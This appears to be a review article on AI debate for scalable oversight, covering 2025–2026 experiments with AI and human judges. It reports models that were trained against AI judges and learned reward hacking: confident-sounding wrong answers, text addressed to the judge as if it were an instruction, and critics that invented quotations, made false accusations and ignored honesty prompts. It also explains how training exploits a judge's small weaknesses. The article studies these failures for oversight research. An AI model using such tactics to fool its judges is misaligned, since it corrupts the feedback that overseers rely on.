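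Carro and colleagues saw few mistaken beliefs corrected because the AI judges knew too much. They therefore ran another version in which they assigned each judge a broader belief, true for half the judgments and false for the other half. In the system prompt, they told the judge to "respond authentically from this perspective". In the final prompt, they told it to use only this belief and the debate, not its general knowledge, and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

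The table shows how often the five proprietary models chose the true statement.

| Judge | True belief: before debate | True belief: after debate | False belief: before debate | False belief: after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 93% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 99% | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 95% | 18% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 100% | 6% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 100% | 4% | 20% |

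Debate made GPT-5.2 even less accurate when it started from a false belief, but this may reflect obedience rather than poor judgment. The debaters had to argue from the two broader beliefs, so the debate made it clearer which statement matched the one GPT-5.2 was supposed to hold. Its answers agreed with the assigned belief 85% of the time before the debate and 97% afterwards. GPT-5.2 was also among the judges that adapted most to changed rules in the safety experiments by Alloula and colleagues.

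Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved the most among the judges with a false belief, and its overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. It may have found the true side's arguments strong enough, which the prompt allowed, or it may have recognised the true statement from its training, which the prompt ruled out. Its score would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the judge followed the prompt.

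When Claude Sonnet 4 heard only a consultant, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one. Both changes would be expected if the judge tends to defer to the only advocate it hears.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found the instructions contradictory, and that how they handled this may partly explain the mixed results. The instructions never specify how strong a reason must be before the judge should abandon its assigned belief, so a judge that kept a false belief after a debate may have failed to learn from the debate or may have followed the instructions.

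#### Panels, voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges decide better than one. They grouped human judges who had read the same debate into threes and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 46% and 65%, and the latter was the best human result in the study. People who felt surer after a debate were right more often, and 74% of those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right. Discussing the debate in a chat room made people more confident but no more accurate.

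All the AI panels consisted of judges with assigned beliefs. The table gives their final accuracy.

| Panel and decision rule | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 54% | 56% |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4, vote weighted by confidence | 55% | 62% |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion | 50% | 48% |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion until they agree | 44% | Not tested |
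| Several models with different personas, discussion | 63% | 64% |

None of the differences between panels of three and seven judges was statistically significant. The seven-judge weighted vote was already 63% accurate before the debate, so the debate accounts for only part of its high final accuracy. Requiring agreement did the most harm. In panels where most judges held the true belief, it reduced accuracy from 93% to 82%, partly because the researchers counted a failure to agree as a wrong answer.

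Mixed panels were less prone to the conformity described earlier. On seven-judge mixed panels, judges in the minority corrected themselves 28% of the time when they were wrong and gave in 11% of the time when they were right. The researchers did not test voting on mixed panels, which might have been the most useful combination.

The design limits what these panels can show, because half of them had a majority with the false belief. If every judge had sided with its assigned belief, majority voting would have been right exactly half the time, and the same-model panels came close to that. Agreeing with the assigned belief also added about 10 points to the stated confidence of judges on these panels, while being right added only 3.5. Voting might work better in practice, provided that the judges' own mistakes differ, since a developer would not deliberately give most of a panel a false belief.

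### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports larger gains for AI judges, on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid of colours. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer. Another copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. A weaker judge read the problem, the answer and the debate, and decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer with no critic.

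The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct answers and one for incorrect ones. A judge therefore can't score well by approving every answer when most are correct. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of the five model pairs and made no significant difference for the other two.

Most of the benefit of debate came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved the answer to 18% of the puzzles after a consultancy and 8% after a debate. Approving a wrong answer is the more serious mistake in training, because it rewards the model for bad work.

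The gain from debate depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's score when it saw only the proposed answer predicted where debate would help, and this difference was close to zero in the two unsuccessful pairs. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that ability alone did not predict where debate would help. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

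A judge could have achieved these gains without following its instructions, by copying the critic's opinion and ignoring everything else. Such a judge would get exactly the same score as the critic. In the successful pairs, the judge's score after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own.

### Verifying a criticism or taking it as testimony

The researchers therefore looked at how the judges reached their verdicts. They distinguish judges that check a criticism from judges that treat it as testimony. If a critic writes that a program fails when the input is 3, the first kind of judge works through the program with that input to see what comes out. The second kind summarises what each debater claimed and decides whom to believe. The prompt for the programming problems required the first approach, with the judge tracing the program through at least one example and not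 simply trusting either debater.

Claude Opus read a sample of the verdicts and recorded whether the judge had checked anything itself. The table covers only correct verdicts.

| Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Checked after consultancy | Checked after debate | Checked with critic's first message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% | 97% |
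| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% | 25% |

This is some of the most direct evidence on instruction following in debates. Once a critic had commented, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped doing the checks its prompt required, even when its verdict was right. Its error rate was 18% after consultancy and 17% after debate, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the skipped checks. The figures are approximate, since each is based on 51 to 89 verdicts and no person checked Claude Opus's readings. Even when the judge wrote out a check, its verdict may not have depended on it.

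The two unsuccessful judges both had an unhelpful critic and a low rate of checking, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' online summary (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), attributes the result to a threshold of judge capability. That explanation fits Qwen3-4B better than gpt-oss-20B. After consultancies on the same set of programming problems, gpt-oss-20B had a higher macro-F1 (0.78) than Qwen3.5-35B (0.69), which gained a great deal from debate. The comparison is rough because the two judges marked different models' answers, but gpt-oss-20B doesn't seem to have been too weak for the task.

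#### Two transcripts

The paper mistakenly presents one judge as an example of failing to verify. The problem was to find the smallest number of grid points that one must block to seal off a disc of radius *n*. The proposed program rounded *n* up to a power of two and multiplied by four, which gives the right output for all three sample inputs. The critic objected that the program printed 4*n* and so failed when *n* was 3 or 0. The judge traced the program, found that it did not print 4*n*, and approved it.

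According to the paper, the judge invented a special case for *n* = 0, and Elasky and colleagues repeat this in their summary. But the full transcript in the paper's appendix shows that the program does contain that special case, so the critic was wrong about the code and the judge was right to reject the objection. The program is incorrect for a reason that neither debater raised. When *n* is 4, it prints 16 instead of 20. The judge did make a mistake when it chose to test *n* = 10 and accepted the program's output of 64, because the correct answer is 56. Still, it had traced the sample inputs as required, and its prompt told it to lean towards approval unless it had a concrete failure. The judge seems to have largely followed its instructions and still been wrong.

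In one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 caught a mistake that both debaters had let through. The proposer's grid contained the original pattern twice, while every worked example contained it once. According to the paper, the critic had raised this objection but then dropped it and agreed with the proposer. The judge compared the grid with the examples and rejected the answer. After a consultancy on the same puzzle, the judge had accepted the proposer's explanation.

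The judge was right to verify this for itself under its own prompt, but doing so would have broken the rule in Barnes and Christiano's proposal that a judge should accept whatever both debaters agree on. A judge that always verifies for itself therefore isn't suited to every kind of debate.

#### Effects of removing the instructions

The researchers also deleted the main verification instructions from the programming prompt: the instruction to trace an example, the warning that proposers are biased, the requirement for a concrete failure and the advice to approve when in doubt. Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 when it judged consultancies and changed very little when it judged debates, so debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7. The researchers had found that when the judge overruled two debaters who both thought the program was correct, it tended to make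 up failures, often through arithmetic mistakes. An instruction to look for failures can therefore make a judge less accurate because the judge follows it.

For gpt-oss-20B, removing the instructions lowered macro-F1 after debates from 0.79 to 0.73. Part of the drop was a formatting problem, since the share of its verdicts a program could read fell from over 99% to 87%. The prompt had at least some influence on both judges, but removing the instructions changed their accuracy in opposite directions.

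### When checking facts makes a judge worse

A judge can also go wrong by checking the wrong thing. One informal experiment used debates about three fictional worlds, so the judge could not already know any of the facts. In each debate, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had a page describing the world and argued over a question about it, one for the correct answer and one for a wrong one. The judge could ask a few yes-or-no questions of a fact-checker, another copy of the model that also had the description.

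The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the larger judge's last figure, which comes from 39.

| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

The debates were the same in each condition, so the extra mistakes came from how the judges used the fact-checker. The smaller judge usually asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and took the confirmation as a reason to believe that debater's whole case. The larger judge more often asked about a claim by the honest debater and got a misleading "no". In one case it asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but didn't say whether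 anyone disputed it. The fact-checker's instructions required it to answer that the text didn't address this, but it answered "no".

That second kind of failure began when the fact-checker ignored its own instructions, so better fact-checking might prevent it. The first kind is a failure to apply something like the 2018 rule that a point must be useful as well as true. The low rate of dishonest wins with no questions is harder to interpret because the experiment didn't include judges who saw the two answers without a debate. Some correct answers may have looked more plausible from the start.

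Judges can struggle to choose what to check, so it may help to have the debaters narrow their disagreement first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a protocol in which two AI advisers jointly reduce a dispute to simpler claims that a weak judge can verify. The protocol raised judge accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. It relies on the advisers' cooperation, which a developer can't assume when one is trying to deceive the judge.

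### Do the two main 2026 studies conflict?

Carro and colleagues found little benefit from debate for AI judges, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found large gains for three of five judges. To put the results on the same scale, the next table shows how often each judge was right before it saw any arguments and after a full debate. It leaves out the judges with assigned beliefs.

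| Judge | Task | Before any arguments | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Science and technology facts | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Science and technology facts | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Science and technology facts | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | Science and technology facts | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | Science and technology facts | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Science and technology facts | 85% | 79% |
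| Llama-3.1-8B | Science and technology facts | 74% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Science and technology facts | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Science and technology facts | 68% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 75% | 78% |

The studies are consistent with each other. Gemini 3 Flash was a judge in both, and its accuracy rose in both, though the small rise on facts could be chance. It gained 16 points on the puzzles, where it had been wrong a quarter of the time, and 3 points on the facts, where it had little room to improve. The small models in Carro and colleagues' study had plenty of room to improve but got worse, largely because of the order of the arguments. To benefit from debate, a judge seems to need both a debater who can tell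 it something new and the ability to use what it is told.

The studies also differed in what information the judge received. In the programming and puzzle experiments, the critic could agree with the proposer, and its prompt on the programming problems described the exercise as a collaboration in which both could win. Its opinion was therefore informative in itself, like a second opinion from a more skilled colleague. Carro and colleagues assigned one debater to each side, so the judge learned nothing from which side a debater took and had to rely on the arguments. Their design is closer to the original proposal, in which one debater's win is the other's loss. The programming and puzzle experiments found larger gains, but the judge there could do well by trusting the critic, and that trust may be misplaced when the critic is rewarded for winning.

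## What happens when debaters are trained to win the judge's verdict?

Training teaches debaters to do whatever wins verdicts, even if the judge's instructions forbid it. A debater that wins by exploiting the judge's errors, instead of arguing well, is hacking the judge. In the most detailed experiment so far, adding an opponent made it much harder for a model to win with wrong answers. But the opponent learned to hack the judge too, so the researchers had to restrict how much it could write.

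### How training finds the judge's weaknesses

The judge's instructions affect training only through the verdicts. If the judge rewards something that its instructions tell it to ignore, training proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. By chance, a few include something irrelevant, such as a declaration that the answer is certain.
2. The judge approves those solutions slightly more often.
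3. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to write solutions like the ones that scored above average.
4. The declaration appears more often in the next batch, and the cycle repeats for as long as it earns extra approval.

Suppose the judge approves 10% of ordinary wrong solutions, but 60% of wrong solutions that include a claim of certainty. If 1% of wrong solutions include such a claim before training, the judge approves 10.5% of all wrong solutions, and a developer who tests the judge on ordinary transcripts will hardly notice the weakness. If training then raises that share to 90%, the same judge approves 55% of wrong solutions.

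A smaller weakness takes longer to exploit. In a simplified model of training, each update multiplies the odds that the model uses a trick by *e*^(*η*Δ), where Δ is the extra reward from the trick and *η* is the size of the update. With *η* at 1 and Δ at 0.05, a trick that starts in 1% of solutions reaches 50% after about 92 updates. Halving Δ doubles this to about 184. Training also searches more efficiently than the 200 independent attempts considered earlier, because it builds on partial successes.

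Tricks that fool the judge may also be easier to learn than the skill the developer wants. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues compared rewards on training problems with rewards on new ones. The difference was large when an answer key supplied the reward and much smaller when an AI judge did. They suggest that a judge's errors recur across many questions, while mathematical skills apply to fewer. If so, a model that learns to fool the judge on a few problems may be able to fool it on most.

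### The August 2026 experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems. The weaker judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

The researchers compared three kinds of training:

- **AI feedback alone.** The model, in the role of Alice, writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
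- **Debate.** The same model, in the role of Bob, reads Alice's solution and writes a critique before the judge decides. Before any penalties, their two rewards add up to 1, so Bob gains whatever Alice loses.
- **Answer key.** A program compares Alice's final answer with the correct one. This gave a rough upper limit for the other two.

In the first two, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

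They defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as training continued. This measures how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of correct answers the judge approves, *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, and *FP* the number of wrong answers it approves. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves 63 of these and rejects 21 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61. If training then leads it to approve 69 of the correct answers but reject only 3 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.20. Its accuracy falls only from 84% to 72%, because most answers are correct and a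 judge that approves nearly everything is usually right.

#### Training on AI feedback alone

With AI feedback alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC declined steadily, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice learned to sound authoritative, rely on unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. She also wrote remarks in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. Such remarks appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. More generally, a transcript may contain text addressed to the judge as if it were an instruction.

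One published transcript concerns a math problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds nine letters in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, and answered 128. But the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or may type other letters before it arrives, so the correct answer is 704. The judge called Alice's reasoning sound and described letter 9 as coming last, without noticing that Alice had put it first.

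The researchers had instructed the judge to ignore persuasive language and consider only whether the answer was correct. The falling MCC shows that the judge's verdicts got worse, but it doesn't show whether Alice's confident tone or her mathematics misled the judge. A judge could try to follow every instruction and still miss the possibility that letter 9 was already typed.

#### Training with an opponent

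With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for AI feedback alone and 77.3% for the answer key, so debate closed 45% of the gap between them.

Peak accuracy improved by only about two percentage points. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent. They combined four debate runs with different settings and compared them with three baseline runs and one answer-key run.

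The stability matters more because a developer using an AI judge on real work usually has no answer key, and so can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there. With AI feedback alone, training would still appear to be going well, judging by the reward.

Bob often helped the judge by pointing out real gaps, which is how debate is supposed to work when the judge is weaker than the debaters. In one problem, Alice's answer depended on a certain sum being about 3.62. Bob objected that the sum could never have that value. The judge checked and found that this value would require three equal numbers whose product was 1, which would make the sum 3. It ruled against Alice, although it never managed to solve the problem itself.

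Alice also took longer to reach her peak under debate, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and used only about half of each batch to train her. Using one model for both roles may have made each role harder to learn, but separate models would have doubled the memory. Less demanding alternatives without an opponent failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of marking one, the model hacked the judge even faster. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to a faster decline.

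### Bob learned to hack the judge too

In early runs without word limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to the judge's bias towards long answers. In a blog post about the study, they add that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They fixed this by limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing his reward if he exceeded the limit. His private reasoning could be any length.

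The researchers think that debate training with current models will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. They base this on a few experiments, but it fits what happened here. The published prompts instruct the judge to assess Bob's critique carefully because he will look for flaws even in a correct solution. If the early runs used similar prompts, this instruction was not enough, and a word limit that software could enforce worked better.

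The limits may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake, and the judge may then miss it. They also didn't make him honest. With 150 words, he used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy remained stable.

Bob had an advantage in any case, because he could read Alice's solution and look for the most effective objection. In the main debate format, Alice could not reply.

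#### Rewards overrode the debaters' instructions

Kenton and colleagues gave Bob one of two prompts. The first described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions and raise only important mistakes. The second instructed him to give the strongest possible evidence against Alice. Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right. By the end he rarely did, and he behaved the same way under both prompts, since he received a higher reward when Alice lost.

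Training had a similar but more favourable effect when the researchers told Alice to give convincing but wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes revealing that she was supposed to be wrong. She then learned to ignore the prompt and solve the problems, because correct answers won more often. Her peak accuracy was similar to that of a model without the misleading prompt.

After enough training, a debater's own instructions therefore have little effect. The judge's instructions still matter because the researchers never update the judge, but only to the extent that the judge applies them.

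The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. Bob then became openly dishonest, inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving Alice a rebuttal restored most of the lost accuracy, and the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. But Alice also began to use capital letters and make accusations. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's, but fell about as quickly in these longer debates as the standard judge's did in the shorter ones. The researchers suggest that how quickly a judge gets worse may matter more for Alice's accuracy than how good it is at the start.

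### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, also on mathematics, and saw more judge hacking. They trained a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters to propose and criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic would first agree with the solution and then condemn it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

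Kenton and colleagues think the two studies differed partly because the Qwen3 model had already nearly mastered the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used. They believe this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially by shortening its reasoning. Wells and colleagues' results were also preliminary, and the reported training curves came from a single random seed. Carro and colleagues (2026) mention both studies and call preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

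A model can get better at mathematics even as its judge gets worse, probably because training compares solutions with one another. If the judge approves only 10% of correct solutions but 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get higher rewards on average, so training still favours them. The same judge would be useless for checking a particular solution, since it would reject 90% of the correct ones. But if the critic wins almost every time, correct and incorrect solutions get nearly equal rewards and the proposer learns little. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the August 2026 runs without word limits.

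How much a developer should worry about a dishonest critic depends on what the debate is for. Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first solution when they use the trained model, so they mostly don't mind if Bob, the critic, lies, as long as Alice learns to be correct. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. But one model plays both roles in their experiment, so the model that developers would deploy also learns to write misleading critiques. The researchers did not test whether learning to do so affects its behaviour elsewhere.

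### Does the opponent have to be trained?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, a model wrote fifty solutions and fifty critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every solution-critique pair. The group then simulated a debater that draws several of its attempts at random and uses the one most likely to win. With ten draws, the debater uses the judge's highest-scored solution 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw.

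On a set of programming problems, the proposer won more often but was correct less often when its solutions were selected this way without a critic. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting the critic's best critiques made no clear difference, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having any competent critic. Adding a rebuttal round improved accuracy on the programming problems and on visual puzzles, but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

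Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the critic, Bob, has to train alongside Alice. In their preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn gave results similar to or worse than AI feedback alone.

Both could be right. Selecting from fifty attempts can only find solutions that the model already writes, one question at a time, whereas training can discover a trick that is very rare at first and spread it to every question. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment also suggest that training the critic might help only under stronger optimisation. Their main experiments could not settle this, because they covered just 28 questions and the judge answered without reasoning first.

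Training also failed at a smaller scale in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), which trained a one-billion-parameter model on prover-estimator debate. The debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator's probabilities or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what debaters can learn through training, and say that the failure isn't merely due to small scale, but that is hard to establish with such a small model. They also found a scoring problem unrelated to training. When the estimator failed to follow the format and give a valid probability, the scoring program recorded zero error, which made its judgement look better on average than it was.

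### Are debaters more persuasive when they believe what they say?

Debate would be safer if honesty had a natural advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues looked for such an advantage in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), using moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. They asked four models each of 300 questions several times and in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated both sides of each question before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

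All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had chosen earlier. This seems to support the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the researchers interpret it that way.

The judge's own opinions could also explain it. One question was whether a personal trainer should claim to have more certifications than they really do. The debaters and the judge would probably all answer no, so a debater arguing for honesty would win more often even if the judge ignored the arguments. When both sides spoke at the same time, the judge gave the same answer to a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were debating and whichever side came first. The researchers conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

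Another result fits this explanation. When GPT-5 compared arguments without knowing what the models believed, it rated arguments as clearer and more relevant when they contradicted the beliefs of the model that wrote them. If the better arguments lost, the judge may not have followed its instruction to decide which debater made the more convincing case. However, GPT-5 rated each argument on its own, and a clear argument can still fail to answer the other side.

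The study therefore supports the limited claim that, before any debate training, models win more often when they argue for what they say they believe. It can't show that true answers win more often, because the questions had no agreed answers and a model can sincerely believe something false. It also doesn't show that the advantage would survive debate training. Even without this training, models often chose to defend the judge's side when the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with their own. In debates where the speakers took turns, the second speaker also won significantly more often in five of the six pairings of models, much as Bob benefited from speaking after Alice.

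### When does exposing a trick make it unprofitable?

The main advantage of debate over a lone AI judge is that each debater has a reason to point out the other's tricks. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debates between better models should lead to more accurate verdicts as long as the models' skill at refuting arguments keeps up with their skill at making them. The judge also has to act on valid refutations and dismiss false accusations, because a debater trained to win will make both.

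Suppose that without an opponent, a trick wins 60% of the time and an honest attempt at a hard problem wins 50%. Training will favour the trick. Now add a critic who always accuses the solver of something. The critic correctly identifies the trick in 80% of the solutions that use it, and makes a false accusation in every other case. The solver loses whenever the judge accepts an accusation.

| Judge | Accepts true accusations | Accepts false accusations | Trick wins | Honest attempt wins |
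|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | – | 60% | 50% |
| Checks each accusation | 90% | 20% | 14% | 40% |
| Can't tell true from false | 50% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Usually ignores the critic | 20% | 10% | 49% | 45% |

Training favours honesty only with the judge that checks accusations. The judge that can't tell true accusations from false ones makes both strategies less successful but leaves the trick ahead of honesty, whatever share of accusations it accepts. This judge resembles the weakened one that accepted Bob's invented quotations. The last judge is slightly able to tell true accusations from false ones, but it acts on too few true ones to remove the trick's advantage.

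The wording of the rules also affects how hard it is for the judge to act on a refutation. Kenton and colleagues instructed their judge to decide by Alice's final answer, so finding a mistake in her reasoning wasn't always enough. She might have reached the right answer anyway, and the judge might then have to solve the problem itself. Under the rule that one refuted point is enough, the judge would only have to confirm a mistake, but it would sometimes rule against a correct answer.

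The August 2026 study also tested whether a critic can learn to lead the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers stopped training Alice and used the answer key to train Bob, the critic, in two ways. He became reasonably good at saying whether Alice's answer was right when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They don't know whether the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

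## Do more capable judges follow instructions more reliably?

More capable models usually follow written instructions better, but not reliably enough for a developer to assume that a strong model will follow its instructions as a judge. A stronger model may understand its instructions better and still not apply them when they contradict its training. It may also face debaters that have improved as much as it has. A very capable judge could also understand a rule and deliberately not follow it, which a weak judge can't do.

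### Understanding and carrying out instructions

The best models now score almost perfectly on older tests of instruction following. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, built from conversations in which the user adds requirements along the way and the final reply must meet all of them. In 1,245 tasks, the requirements were about form, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, and a program checked them. The researchers kept a task only if a leading model had met every requirement in at least one of up to eight attempts.

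The best of the fourteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every requirement on 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Making a model bigger helped less than letting it reason before it answered.

| Change | Tasks passed before | Tasks passed after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 grows from 4 to 27 billion parameters | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5 9B reasons before answering | 16% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 27B reasons before answering | 22% | 38% |
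| gpt-oss-120B goes from low to high reasoning effort | 13% | 23% |

Another 1,471 tasks used instructions about meaning, such as keeping a persona or staying within a certain scope. These are closer to the rules of a debate. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but tasks had almost seven requirements on average, and the models met all of them on only 53% to 77% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but the researchers had used it to write these tasks and kept only the ones it could solve.

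Adding requirements gave the model more chances to miss one, even though each was no harder to meet. A judge with a long list of rules has the same problem. If it applies each of ten rules 98% of the time, independently, it applies all ten in about 82% of debates. Many of those lapses won't change the verdict, but debaters in training have an incentive to find the ones that do.

The study also found that strong models applied the same written criteria differently. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120B marked the same responses to the second set of tasks, and a model's score varied by 7.1 percentage points on average depending on the judge. Much of the disagreement was systematic, since Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for twelve of the fourteen models and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for thirteen. At least one judge must have misapplied the criteria, unless they were too vague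 to have a single right answer.

A model can also do a task well without doing it as instructed. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), AI agents with written guidance often achieved the goal more than 90% of the time, with little difference between models. But several models scored 20 to 30 points below the strongest ones on following the instructions. The equivalent in debate is a judge that reaches the right verdict by a method other than the one it was told to use.

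#### Does longer reasoning help?

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested fifteen models and found that reasoning step by step could make them worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that compliance fell as the reasoning got longer, possibly because the original request was then further back in the text. Repeating the requirement at the end of the reasoning improved compliance but made the models slightly worse at solving the problem.

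Later results are more favourable. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted violations of instructions by thirteen models on business tasks. GPT-5, which reasons before answering, had the fewest, with 660, but DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons, had 1,061. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that reasoning made models better at meeting requirements that take planning across the whole answer, but worse at getting exact details of form right, where one stray word counts as a failure.

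That would be a good trade for a debate judge, because its verdict is short and software can check the format, whereas a rule such as "decide only the final claim" takes several steps to apply. However, all these tests measure whether a model writes what it was told to write. A judge's most important instructions are about how to decide, and the text may not show when it has broken them.

### When the rules conflict with the judge's training

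Comparisons between generations of models give mixed results. When researchers replaced the reference answers with wrong ones, GPT-5 kept grading by the reference, while the older GPT-4o often didn't. But in tests with altered safety policies, more accurate models were not consistently more steerable, and two leading models from the same period, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were at opposite ends of the steerability range.

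In a debate experiment that allows a comparison by size, Carro and colleagues told judges to adopt beliefs that were sometimes false. Gemini 3 Flash could evidently identify most of the true statements, but it nearly always chose the false one when its assigned belief was false. Before the debate, the five proprietary models chose the statement that matched their assigned belief about 85% to 97% of the time, averaged over true and false beliefs. For the three small open-weight models, the researchers used demographic personas and altered internal activations in addition to giving instructions, but the best combination of methods reached only 79%.

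Larger models therefore seem better at setting aside what they know when a prompt tells them to. But the small models may have failed because they misunderstood which statement fitted the belief. Playing a role is also a familiar request, so doing it well doesn't show that a large model would set aside a standard it was trained to defend. The safety experiments suggest that some won't.

More capable judges are also not consistently more obedient. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the programming judges were instructed to check the debaters' claims themselves. The next table shows how often they did so in debates they judged correctly, alongside how many of the problems they could solve alone.

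| Judge | Problems solved alone | Checked claims after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 53% |

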